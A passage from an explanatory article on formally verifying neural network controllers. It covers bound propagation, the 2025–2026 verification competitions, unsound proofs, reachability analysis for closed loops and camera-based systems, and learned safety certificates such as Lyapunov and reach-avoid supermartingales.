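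In the small network above, suppose the tool splits only the first unit and considers the active case, where $x \ge 0$ and the unit outputs $x$. Using the upper line for the second unit gives $y \ge (x-1)/2$. The minimum of this expression over the whole box is −1, at $x = -1$, which the active case excludes. The tool therefore subtracts $\beta x$, with $\beta \ge 0$. This cannot raise the expression where $x \ge 0$, so the bound remains valid. With $\beta = 1/2$, the expression equals −0.5 everywhere, so the bound rises from −1 to −0.5. Splitting the second unit as well raises it to zero.

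These calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, which suit graphics processors. Li and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of pieces of the input region at once.

### Results from the 2026 competition

Developers compare their tools every year in a contest called VNN-COMP. In 2025, eight teams took part, and the main track had 16 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists 13 tools and 24 sets.

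The ACAS Xu networks are now easy to check. Applying the ten original rules to the 45 networks gives 186 cases. Three tools solved all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per case, including those on which Reluplex ran out of time. They proved that the rule holds in 139 cases and found violations in the other 47. One of the tools, PyRAT, took less than three seconds for each of the first 45 cases.

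α,β-CROWN came first overall and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 rules about VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those rules covered changes to only a single pixel. It proved 123 of 200 rules about two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Transformers contain nonlinear operations besides ReLU, and each kind needs its own enclosing lines.

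Training can make a network easier to verify, but this lowers its accuracy. One competition network, trained to resist small changes to its input, correctly classifies 84% of a standard set of small photographs. α,β-CROWN could prove for 66% of the photographs that the answer stays correct when every colour value changes by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a similar network and changes of up to 8 steps, the figures are 57% and 35%.

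Katz and colleagues showed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed violation is quick to check, but finding one is at least as hard as solving any other problem whose solutions are quick to check, such as the logic problem 3-SAT. One set of competition problems consists of 100 3-SAT formulas, each with up to 100 variables, rewritten as networks, and four tools solved them all. NP-completeness does not show that verification must take exponential time, but nobody has a method that is fast on every network, and a developer cannot be sure in advance that a tool will finish.

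### False proofs

Anyone can check a reported violation by running the network on the input that caused it. A reported proof is a claim that no such input exists, which is much harder to check, and a bug in the verification tool can make that claim false.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *SoundnessBench* by training 26 small networks with 206 planted violations. They placed the violations where the usual search methods would miss them, then ran well-known tools on the networks. On one network, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported proofs for all nine cases with a planted violation.

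The two tools shared a software library that wrongly treated two settings of a pooling layer (which averages neighbouring values) as always equal. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. Agreement between tools is weak evidence if they can share a mistake, as with the separately written programs that Butler and Finelli discussed.

The competition can miss such errors too. In 2026 the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer cases, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This may be a real advance, but a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed, because the designers had removed the cases where a standard search found a violation, and no tool found one in any of the 200. Zhou and colleagues describe a similar result from 2023, when the tool Marabou scored 100% on a set of vision transformer problems with proofs that later turned out to be unsound.

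It is safer for the tool to write out its proof so that a separate program can check each step. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring such proofs is a longer-term goal for the competition.

Rounding is another source of error. Most tools model the network with exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds after every operation. In standard floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 differs from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). The network on the aircraft therefore computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof. Reluplex itself used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their checks on the accumulated error do not guarantee soundness.

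Until 2026, VNN-COMP allowed a small tolerance when checking violations, so one tool's proof and another's counterexample could in principle both count as correct. Now a counterexample overturns a proof only if it breaks the original rule, with no tolerance, when the organisers run the network on a fixed software version. Developers can protect a proof against rounding error by requiring $F(x)$ to exceed a small margin instead of zero, if they can show that the error stays below that margin.

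### Rules about what a camera sees

All the ACAS Xu rules concern distances, angles and speeds, so $X$ can be written as a list of ranges. Fink and colleagues give a similar example from industrial control, that a temperature must never exceed 60°C. Even there, they write, a safety engineer, a control engineer and a formal methods expert often need several rounds to agree on an exact statement.

The rule "brake for a pedestrian" is far harder to state. For a network that receives camera images, $X$ would have to contain exactly the images that show a pedestrian in the car's path, at any distance and in any clothing or light. Nobody knows how to write that set as conditions on pixels. A program that could decide which images belong to the set would be a perfect pedestrian detector.

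Researchers usually prove local robustness instead. They take one image with a known label and let $X$ contain every image that differs from it by at most a small amount in each pixel. This rules out some real failures. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard camera image in which changing one pixel makes a network classify a red traffic light as green. But when a pedestrian takes one step to the left, many pixels change by far more than 2 levels out of 255, so the proof does not cover the new image.

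Some competition problems use changes that could happen in the physical world. In one set, a camera in a room turns slightly or moves a tiny distance, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 cases in this set.

Another approach attaches a second network, called a generator, to the controller. The generator produces images from a few numbers. One set of problems uses a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway by camera. The generator receives the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The generator and controller form a network with four inputs, and $X$ is again a list of ranges. In each of the 60 cases, the task is to determine whether the steering output stays close to a simple linear formula. Nine tools solved all 60.

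Such a proof covers every image that the generator can produce from those ranges. It does not cover wet taxiways at night if the generator has never learned to generate images of them. Checking how well the generated images match real ones requires camera data from real taxiways.

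## Can the controller and the machine it steers be proved safe together?

Software can prove that a small network and the machine it controls stay safe together for a limited time, often a few seconds, if the machine behaves as its equations predict. The proof has to follow the closed loop through time, because a static rule about the network is not enough. Julian and Kochenderfer found that when pilots responded slowly, VerticalCAS could give a defensible advisory in every state and still bring the aircraft too close through a series of reversals.

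The usual method is reachability analysis. The reachable set contains every state that the machine can get to from a given set of starting states. A tool computes it one control period at a time:

1. Bound the network's output over the whole current set of states, for example by bound propagation.
2. Put those states and outputs through the plant's equations, which gives a set that contains every state the machine can be in at the next control step.
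3. Enclose the states that the machine passes through in between.
4. Check whether any of these states are unsafe, and if none are, repeat from the new set.

If the sets avoid the unsafe states up to the time limit, the tool has verified the system. Each set must be an over-approximation, which may contain extra states but never leaves out a real one. Exact sets usually can't be computed. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) points out that for a broad class of systems, no algorithm can always decide whether an unsafe state is reachable. If a set overlaps the unsafe states, the overlap may come only from the extra states, so the result is "unknown" unless the tool finds an actual run that breaks the rule.

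### How over-approximation grows

Suppose a cart starts within 1 m of the centre of a track and must stay within 2 m of it. Once a second, a network reads the position $x$ and moves the cart by $u = -x/2$, which halves its distance from the centre. Interval arithmetic bounds $x$ between −1 and 1 and $u$ between −0.5 and 0.5, so it bounds the new position $x+u$ between −1.5 and 1.5. After two steps the bound is 2.25 m, which exceeds the 2 m limit, so the proof fails. After ten steps the bound is 58 m, although the cart is actually within a millimetre of the centre.

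As in a single network, interval arithmetic ignores the link between two quantities, so its bounds include the case where the cart is at the right-hand end and moves further right. A tool can keep the link by writing the position as $x = z$ and the control as $u = -z/2$, with $z$ between −1 and 1, so that the new position is $z/2$. A zonotope does this in several dimensions, using a centre point plus a list of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. Applying linear equations to a zonotope gives another zonotope without any error.

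A real network's output is not a straight line, so the tool adds a term for the difference between the two. If the output can differ from $-x/2$ by up to 0.1 m, the bound on the cart's position falls from 1 m to 0.6 m, then to 0.4 m, and eventually levels off at 0.2 m.

Boxes also grow too large when a set rotates. A square turned by 45 degrees needs an upright box 1.4 times as wide. If each new box must enclose the previous box after it turns, then after eight turns the square is back where it began, but the box is 16 times as wide. Engineers call this the wrapping effect. A zonotope avoids it by rotating with the set.

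Many plants have nonlinear equations, such as ones containing the sine of an angle. Tools often handle these with Taylor models, which *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes as a polynomial plus an interval. The polynomial approximates the nonlinear function, and the interval bounds the error.

Cutting the starting set into pieces helps too, because a curve is closer to a straight line over a short range. In one of Shen and Chou's tests, using eight pieces reduced the volume of the reachable set from 92 to 28 and took 4.8 milliseconds instead of 2.1. But halving the range of each of 12 state variables already gives 4,096 pieces.

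None of this removes the growth over long periods. For a drone with a learned controller, Shen and Chou compared their computed sets with sets estimated from simulated runs. The typical computed set was 1.9 times as large over the standard period. Over a period five times as long, it was 18.6 times as large, excluding the 42% of cases in which the computed set became infinite. With eight pieces, the ratio for the longer period fell to 6.2 and the share of infinite cases fell to 24%.

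In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) lay a grid over the state space instead of using set shapes, and calculate how close to danger the machine can come from each grid point. They compared this with NNV, a tool that encloses its sets in boxes at each step, for a rover driving towards an obstacle. NNV's set of dangerous starting states was 1.9 times as large as the grid's over half a second and 3.2 times as large over 2.5 seconds. The grid is practical because the rover has only three state variables. With 100 points per variable, the rover needs a million grid points, but a drone with 12 variables would need $10^{24}$.

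### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP is a friendly yearly competition for tools that verify closed loops. In 2026, Sasaki and colleagues ran four tools on the same hardware. CORA uses a curved kind of zonotope. CROWN-Reach combines the network bounds of α,β-CROWN with Taylor models, and JuliaReach combines Taylor models with zonotopes. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes the network adjusts its output continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so its results are for slightly different systems. The table shows results for six of the 12 problems. A dash means the tool reported no result.

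| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | verified, 3.2 s | verified, 2.9 s | verified, 0.5 s | verified, 0.1 s |
| Quadrotor | verified, 33 s | verified, 3,466 s | unknown | – |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | unknown | verified, 67 s | verified, 825 s | – |
| Airplane | violated, 6.8 s | violated, 6.1 s | violated, 1.9 s | – |
| Navigation, standard controller | verified, 412 s | verified, 135 s | not verified | – |
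| Navigation, robust controller | verified, 2.3 s | verified, 22 s | verified, 7.6 s | verified, 33 s |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | unknown | – |

No tool was best on every problem. The quadrotor, a drone with four rotors and 12 state variables, has to settle at a given height within five seconds. CROWN-Reach split the drone's starting set into 1,024 pieces and took about 100 times as long as CORA. JuliaReach could verify the drone only for a starting set one-hundredth as wide in each direction. Only CORA failed on the double pendulum.

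How a controller was trained can matter more for verification than how large it is. The navigation problem has one robot and two controllers of the same size. The developers trained the standard controller on individual states. They trained the robust one on sets of states, so that small changes in its input would have little effect. CORA verified the robust controller about 180 times as fast as the standard one, and CROWN-Reach needed 25 pieces for it instead of 640.

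Spacecraft docking remained unsolved, although its equations are linear. The craft must keep its speed below a limit that falls as it approaches its target, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this curved limit. The stated starting ranges also leave little margin, since at one corner the craft is already within 0.01 m/s of the limit. Simulated runs looked stable, but the reachable set CORA computed grew uncontrollably. JuliaReach could prove the speed rule only after halving the range of starting speeds.

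Frequent control steps also make verification harder, because the error can grow at each step. A controller that balances a pole on a cart acts 50 times a second for ten seconds, or 500 steps in total. CORA verified it only after shrinking the starting set to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves 2.6% of its volume.

The verdicts were almost the same as in 2025, though JuliaReach had become much faster on several problems. None of the networks has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, whereas tools that check a network on its own can handle far larger ones. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) concludes that the best tools cannot yet handle the network sizes and plants of real autonomous systems.

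### How the pilot changes the verdict

In the competition's version of VerticalCAS, the ownship is 129 to 133 ft above the intruder and descending towards it, with 25 seconds left until the aircraft lose their horizontal separation. The two aircraft must stay more than 100 ft apart vertically at each of the next ten one-second steps. If the pilot has to change speed to follow a "do not climb", "do not descend", "descend" or "climb" advisory, the acceleration may be g/4, 7g/24 or g/3. For the strengthened advisories, it is always g/3.

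The organisers let tools fix the pilot's behaviour in one of two ways. The mid-range pilot always picks the middle acceleration, and the worst-case pilot always picks the one that brings the ownship closer to the intruder. CORA and CROWN-Reach analysed both pilots and returned the same verdict in every case.

| Descent rate at the start | Mid-range pilot | Worst-case pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | verified | verified |
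| 22.5 ft/s | verified | violated |
| 25.5 ft/s | violated | violated |
| 28.5 ft/s | violated | violated |

The second row is easy to check by hand. Suppose the ownship starts 129 ft above the intruder and VerticalCAS immediately advises the pilot to stop descending. If the pilot responds at 7g/24, the aircraft get no closer than 103 ft. At g/4, they are 98 ft apart after three seconds. With the same network, a difference of about 1.3 ft/s² in the pilot's response changes the verdict.

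In the last two rows, no advisory from the network could have satisfied the rule, because from 129 ft and 25.5 ft/s, even an immediate response at g/3 brings the aircraft within 99.5 ft. A violation of this rule is not a near mid-air collision, because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation.

The verification also covers fewer cases than the word "verified" may suggest. The full rule covers every sequence of pilot choices, and up to three choices at each of ten steps gives up to 59,049 sequences. Each fixed pilot covers only one sequence for a given starting state. Picking the most dangerous acceleration at every step does not necessarily produce the most dangerous sequence, because a different early choice could lead the network to issue a worse advisory later. Both fixed pilots also respond immediately.

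### Repairing a controller that fails

When verification fails, developers can retrain the network, but this may introduce new faults elsewhere. Blocking the last action before a safety violation is often useless, because a car that is already too close and going too fast will crash whatever it does next. Kresse and colleagues' method, ReachECO, works backwards from the violation to the point where a different action would still have helped.

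ReachECO applies to controllers that divide the state space into cells and take a single fixed action in each, so it can use the exact action instead of a bound on it. It computes reachable sets until one leads to an unsafe state, then tries other actions from the states just before. If none is safe, it goes back one more step and looks for a safe sequence one step longer. Two repairs may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver combines the repairs, and verification resumes from the earliest changed step.

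Kresse and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that had to steer around two obstacles. The original controller had no collisions in 1,000 random runs, but reachability analysis found a possible one after three control steps. ReachECO changed the action in 39 cells and verified the new controller within 42 seconds. The random runs almost never entered some of those cells. Real collisions may occur there rarely, or the possible collisions may come only from states that over-approximation added. By the rule of three, 1,000 runs without a collision show only that the collision rate is below about 0.3%, so rare real collisions remain possible.

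The method also verified three docking controllers all the way to the target, over more than 850 control steps. One needed no repair, one needed changes in five cells, and the third needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a percent of its total. Kresse and colleagues trained these controllers themselves, and the competition's docking network remains unverified. For cruise control they obtained proofs that hold for unlimited time, but in their model the car in front never changes speed.

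Developers can also take verification into account during training. Shen and Chou's tool, DiffReach, calculates how the size of the reachable set changes with each weight in the network. Training can then minimise

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \log(1 + V),$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ measures how badly the controller does its job, $V$ is the total width of the reachable sets, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Networks trained this way performed almost as well as ordinary ones and had much smaller reachable sets. DiffReach is also fast enough to use during operation. A robot arm pushing a T-shaped block recomputed its plan and reachable sets about ten times a second.

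In some of these experiments, the plant model was also a network, and the same penalty applied to it. This needs care because the penalty can shrink the reachable set by making the model underestimate how far the real object might move. Shen and Chou found only a slight loss of accuracy, and they state that the guarantees hold for the learned model.

### Controllers that see through a camera

With a camera in the loop, the tool also needs the set of images the controller could receive in each state, which no equation gives. One option is to attach an image generator to the controller, as in the taxiway problem from VNN-COMP. The generator's inputs are the state and a few numbers for conditions such as lighting, and reachability analysis proceeds as before.

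*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies this to emergency braking. A car approaches a stationary obstacle from up to 60 m away at up to 30 m/s. Twenty times a second, one network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel image and another sets the brakes. The researchers divided the starting states into 10,000 cells. With greyscale images, an earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided. The new method decided them all, verifying 6,536 and finding crashes in 3,464, and took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor.

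Most of those crashes have little to do with the networks. The strongest braking in the model is 7.9 m/s², so a car travelling at 30 m/s needs 57 m to stop. By the same calculation, no controller could avoid a crash from about 3,150 of the cells.

Much of the progress came from backward analysis, which computes the states that can lead to a crash. Showing that the car never enters those states accounted for 3,774 of the verified cells. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) had already combined forward and backward analysis for controllers that read the state directly.

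With colour images and a simpler distance-estimating network than the original, the method decided more than 80% of the cells in 550 hours, and the researchers had yet to analyse nearly all of the rest. Developers may have to give up some accuracy to make a network easier to verify. In a separate comparison, the researchers verified 120 cells in ten hours with a small network of the simpler type, but only 10 with one of the original type and size. The small network's distance estimates were off by 0.38 m on average, compared with 0.17 m for the larger one.

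The generator is the weak point. The bounds get looser as its images become more varied, and *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) attributes this conflict to the fact that generators are designed for variety. That paper uses a generator that produces exactly one image per state, which makes verification easier but leaves out changes in light or weather at a given position. Akinwande and colleagues include such changes, and their images match held-out ones better than those of earlier generators. However, the held-out images came from a driving simulator, and no proof connects the generator to a real camera.

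Small details in real scenes can cause a controller to fail. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) studied a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera, and found starting positions from which the network steered the aircraft off the runway. In one of these cases, covering a runway marking in the images kept the aircraft on course. An image generator that blurred or omitted the marking would have hidden the failure.

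The other option is to leave out the images and assume a limit on the perception error. Lin and colleagues did this for a similar taxiing system, which estimates the aircraft's heading and distance from the centreline. They measured the errors on test images from a flight simulator, set limits that covered a chosen share of them, and assumed the worst error within those limits at every moment for 20 seconds. The aircraft stayed on the runway when the limits covered 99.68% of the observed errors, but could leave it when they covered 99.7%. Adjusting two numbers in the steering rule made it safe at 99.7% too.

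Assuming the worst error at every moment is stricter than random testing. For a rover with growing position errors, Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from each starting state, but missed many states from which the rover could crash. But the taxiing proof leaves out the largest 0.32% of errors. At one image a second, one of these errors would occur about every five minutes. A single one might do no harm, but they are likely to cluster because consecutive images show almost the same scene. Fog or a wet runway could also make all the errors larger than any in the test images.

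Some researchers calculate the probability of failure instead of trying to prove safety with certainty. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) models the camera and network of Boeing's experimental taxiing system together and calculates the probability that the aircraft eventually leaves the taxiway or turns too far from the taxiway's direction. This calculation also relies on the test images being representative.

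### The plant in the proof and the plant in the world

A closed-loop proof applies only to the equations used to model the system, and small changes to them can reverse the result. In the competition's single pendulum problem, a controller must bring a tilted pendulum to within 1 radian of upright in half a second and keep it there for another half-second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified that the controller does this, using a model in which it reads the angle every 0.05 seconds and holds its output constant between readings. immrax modelled a controller that reacts continuously and found a run in which the pendulum arrives too late.

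Both verdicts can be correct for their own models. Here engineers know which model is right, because they choose how often the controller acts. They know much less about friction, wear or wind. The pendulum in this problem has no friction and a gravity of 1 instead of 9.8, and the quadrotor's equations leave out wind.

A proof can allow for such effects by including a disturbance of limited size. For example, one of the competition's vehicles has a small unknown error in its acceleration, and the proof covers every value of that error within the limit. Raising the limit covers more of what the real machine might do, but it also enlarges the reachable set, and eventually the proof fails.

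The limit has to come from measurements, and a short series of measurements can easily miss a rare gust or a part that is about to break. Shen and Chou suggest estimating the model's error from data and enlarging the reachable sets to match. The proof would then hold only with the confidence the data support, and only in conditions like those in which the engineers collected the data.

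## Can a controller be trained together with a proof of its safety?

Developers can train a controller together with a certificate, a function whose properties prove that the closed loop is safe or stable. The proof holds for unlimited time, whereas reachability analysis usually covers a few seconds. So far, joint training has worked mainly for systems with known equations and at most about ten state variables.

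Reachability analysis follows the system through time, so its errors can build up. A certificate assigns a number to every state, and a verifier only has to check how that number changes over one step. For the cart whose controller halves its distance $x$ from the centre every second, we can use $V(x) = x^2$. Each step turns $x^2$ into $x^2/4$, so $V$ decreases from every position except the centre. A cart that starts within 1 m of the centre therefore stays within 1 m forever, whereas interval arithmetic gave a bound of 58 m after ten steps.

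### Lyapunov, barrier and contraction certificates

The function $V$ in this example is a Lyapunov function, the usual certificate of stability. It proves that a system settles at a goal state $x^*$. If $g(x)$ is the state one step after $x$, the conditions are

$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ V(g(x)) < V(x) \ \text{ for all other } x.$$

*Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) compares $V$ to energy, because a system that keeps losing energy must eventually come to rest.

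These conditions usually hold only in part of the state space. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN checks a box of states, but a system can leave the box even while $V$ is falling. Li and colleagues therefore certify only the part of the box where $V$ is below some level $\rho$. For each state in the box, the verifier must prove either that $V$ is at least $\rho$, or that the next state is still in the box and $V$ has fallen by a fixed fraction. A system that starts in the certified part can't leave it, because each step keeps the system in the box and $V$ below $\rho$.

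A barrier function $h$ proves that a system stays out of unsafe states. It is at most zero on all starting states and above zero on all unsafe ones, and it satisfies

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \le -\gamma\, h(x), \qquad \gamma > 0.$$

The system would have to cross the boundary where $h = 0$ to reach an unsafe state, but $h$ cannot increase there. Engineers also use barrier functions to correct a controller's commands during operation.

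Contraction metrics suit systems that follow a changing plan, such as a drone flying a route. The metric is a positive definite matrix $M(x)$ that defines a distance between nearby states, and this distance has to shrink at a fixed rate $\lambda$. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small difference between two states changes, the condition is

$$\dot M + MJ + J^{\top}M + 2\lambda M \prec 0,$$

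where $\prec 0$ means that the matrix on the left is negative definite. Any two trajectories then approach each other. The planned route is itself a trajectory, so the drone converges to it.

### The training loop

For a few kinds of system, engineers can calculate a certificate directly. If the closed loop is linear and stable, solving one matrix equation gives a Lyapunov function. For most other systems they used to design certificates by hand, which Dawson and colleagues say took a good deal of intuition and luck. The newer approach represents the certificate as a second neural network and trains it alongside the controller:

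1. Train an initial controller, usually by reinforcement learning.
2. Adjust both networks to reduce a loss that measures how badly they break the certificate's conditions at a set of sample states.
3. Have a verifier search the whole region for a counterexample, a state where a condition fails.
4. If it finds any, add them to the sample states and return to step 2. If it proves that there are none, stop.

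For a Lyapunov function that has to fall by a fraction $\kappa$ at each step, the loss could be

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\{0,\; V(g(x_i)) - (1-\kappa)V(x_i)\}.$$

A loss of zero means that the condition holds at all $N$ samples, but it could still fail between them, so the loop needs step 3. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes this approach as making an educated guess and then checking it. The guarantee depends only on the final check, however rough the training is. If the loop runs out of time, the developers have neither proved the controller safe nor shown it to be unsafe.

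The counterexample loop often runs out of time. Li and colleagues report that it typically needs a specially designed starting point, and that the networks it produces can be hard to verify. They recommend certified training, which divides the region into boxes and uses the verifier to calculate a guaranteed bound on each condition over each box. The loss penalises bad bounds as well as bad samples, so training improves the bounds directly. For a drone confined to a vertical plane, the resulting model was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

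### Random disturbances

A gust can push a drone away from its goal however good the controller is, so with random disturbances $V$ cannot fall at every step. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, require it to fall only on average. Their certificate is called a reach-avoid supermartingale. (A supermartingale is a random sequence whose expected next value is never above its current value.) To prove that the system reaches its goal without first entering an unsafe state, with probability at least $p$, they need a continuous function $V$ with four properties:

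- $V(x) \ge 0$ for every state.
- $V(x) \le 1$ for every starting state.
- $V(x) \ge 1/(1-p)$ for every unsafe state.
- Outside the goal, wherever $V(x) \le 1/(1-p)$, the expected value of $V$ after one step is at most $V(x) - \varepsilon$, for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$.

For $p = 0.99$, the threshold $1/(1-p)$ is 100. Imagine a huge number of runs from the same starting state, and stop each run when it reaches the goal or when $V$ reaches 100. The average of $V$ over all the runs starts at 1 or less and never rises. Let $q$ be the share of runs in which $V$ reaches 100. These runs contribute at least $100q$ to the average, and the others cannot pull it down because $V$ is never negative. So

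$$100\,q \le 1, \qquad q \le 0.01.$$

Every unsafe state has a $V$ of at least 100, so at most 1% of runs can enter one before reaching the goal.

The $\varepsilon$ ensures that the other 99% of runs reach the goal instead of running forever. Each step lowers the average by at least $\varepsilon$ times the share of runs still going. Because the average starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below zero, runs last at most $1/\varepsilon$ steps on average. A run therefore stops with probability 1, and it stops at the goal with probability at least 0.99.

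Here is an invented example. A robot moves along a row of numbered cells. It starts in cell 1, its goal is cell 0, and there is a staircase at cell 6. At each step it moves one cell towards the goal with probability 0.9 and slips one cell the other way with probability 0.1. Let $V = 3^{k-1}$ in cell $k$, which gives 1 at the start and 243 at the staircase. The expected value after one step is

$$0.9 \cdot \frac{V}{3} + 0.1 \cdot 3V = 0.6\,V,$$

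so $V$ falls by 40% on average and all the conditions hold. This proves that the robot falls down the stairs in at most 1 run in 243. The true figure is about 1 in 66,000. A valid certificate can be very pessimistic, and a different choice of $V$ would give a tighter bound.

### The price of a high probability

The robot has only a few states to check. In a continuous state space, Žikelić and colleagues lay a grid over the region and check a stricter condition at the grid points:

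$$\mathbb{E}[V(\text{next state})] < V(x) - \tau K.$$

Here $\tau$ is the grid spacing and $K$ bounds how much the two sides can change per unit of distance, so the margin $\tau K$ accounts for the states between grid points. To bound the expected value, the verifier divides the possible disturbances into small ranges, finds the worst case in each with interval arithmetic, and weights it by the range's probability.

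Their highest verified success probabilities within a three-hour limit were 93.3% for a simple two-variable system, 92.1% for an inverted pendulum and 90.4% for steering between two obstacles. They also tried to repair controllers given only a fifth of the usual initial training. The loop failed on all three tasks when it could change only the certificate. When it could also change the controller, it reached 96.7% on the two-variable system and 80.9% on the obstacle task but still failed on the pendulum. Joint training helps, but the loop needs a reasonable controller to start from.

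A 90% guarantee still allows one failure in every ten runs. Higher guarantees take more computation because $V$ has to rise from 1 at the starting states to $1/(1-p)$ at the unsafe ones. For a success probability of 99.9999%, it has to rise to a million over the same distance. A steeper $V$ means a larger $K$, which requires a finer grid.

Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, avoid most of this computation by training a network to represent the logarithm of $V$. To certify a probability of 99.9999%, the logarithm only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. In one of their worked examples, for a probability of 99.99%, the grid can be more than 60 times coarser in each dimension, which means over 3,600 times fewer points with two state variables. They also found tighter limits on how steep a network can be.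 With both improvements, they verified probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

By the rule of three, a test would need 3 million runs without a failure to support the same figure of one failure in a million runs. But the guarantee covers only one run, and if a run takes a minute, that rate is 6 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour. The figure usually quoted for airliners is 10⁻⁹ per hour. This method cannot certify exactly 100% safety when there are unsafe states, because $1/(1-p)$ is infinite at $p = 1$.

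### A drone with ten state variables

In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) trained a controller and a contraction metric for a quadrotor with ten state variables. Each network had two hidden layers of 32 units. The certified region covers positions up to 10 m from the centre along each axis, speeds up to 5 m/s along each axis, roll and pitch up to 22.5 degrees, and thrust within a third of the drone's weight. Training began with a region one-hundredth as wide, enlarged it each time the loss reached zero, and took 644 seconds on a desktop computer.

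The contraction condition involves a 10-by-10 matrix whose entries depend on the state. Bound propagation gives a range for each entry, and the condition has to hold for every matrix within those ranges. Covering every combination of extreme values would require checking $2^{100}$ matrices, or about $10^{30}$, but an existing theorem shows that $2^{10}$, or 1,024, are enough. The number doubles with each extra state variable, so 30 variables would require about a billion.

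The guarantee is narrower than the size of the region suggests. Trajectories are guaranteed to converge only if they and the paths between them stay inside the region, which Harapanahalli and colleagues have not proved. Their training also lets the ordinary distance between two trajectories grow up to sevenfold before it shrinks. Using the simpler of their two methods to allow for this growth, we calculate that the proof covers a drone meant to hover at the centre only if it starts within about 6 cm of its planned position and about 3 degrees of its planned angles. The other method, which is exact, may cover more starting states but is hard to compute.

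The controller did much better than this in simulation. From all 100 random starting states across the region, the drone converged to a knot-shaped route, although it sometimes left the region on the way. The proof also assumes that the drone can carry out any command, however large. Harapanahalli and colleagues leave limits on the commands and a proof that the drone stays in the region for future work.

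### Reusing a proof that already exists

For some well-studied problems, mathematicians have proved that a family of controllers is safe. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* introduced VerSAILLE, which extends such proofs to neural networks. VerSAILLE starts from a control envelope, a rule that lists the allowed actions in each state. In cruise control, for instance, the car may always brake fully, but it may keep its speed or accelerate only if the gap to the car in front is large enough. The network can choose among the allowed actions to save fuel or give a smoother ride.

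To apply the method, someone first proves in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that control physical systems, that any controller inside the envelope avoids a collision however long it runs. This proof also identifies an invariant, a set of states that such a controller never leaves. Software then turns the envelope into a formula relating the state to the chosen action, and a network verifier proves that the network's action satisfies the formula for every state in the invariant. This last step only checks a static rule, so no errors build up over time.

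The formulas are often nonlinear. For example, a car's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed. Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so a companion method, Mosaic, encloses the curves between straight lines and then checks any apparent violation against the exact formula.

This method was applied to eight VerticalCAS networks, each with 270 ReLU units. The intruder flew level within 8,000 ft of the ownship's altitude, the ownship climbed or descended at up to 100 ft/s, and 6 to 40 seconds remained. The networks used after the advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed in 21 and 17 minutes, respectively. The other six failed, and listing all their unsafe regions took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours per network. In one case, the network reversed a climb advisory to a strengthened descent, and a near mid-air collision followed six seconds later.

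The two successful proofs do not show that any encounter is safe from start to finish. VerticalCAS switches networks whenever its advisory changes, so it can switch from a network that passed to one that failed. The analysis also left out "clear of conflict" advisories, and even the two networks that passed had counterexamples when the intruder was climbing or descending.

VerSAILLE can also show that a controller is unsafe despite good average performance. The researchers trained a network to steer an airship in random wind, and it performed very well on average. The analysis showed that it was unsafe in large parts of the state space, because unlikely gusts could make it fail. The researchers say that the main obstacle to further case studies is a shortage of neural controllers that are safe for unlimited time.

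### When the model is wrong

All these methods need equations for the plant. Žikelić and colleagues also need a bounded state space, a known limit on how sharply the plant responds to small changes, and the probability distribution of the disturbances. Engineers have to estimate that distribution, and their estimate can miss rare gusts.

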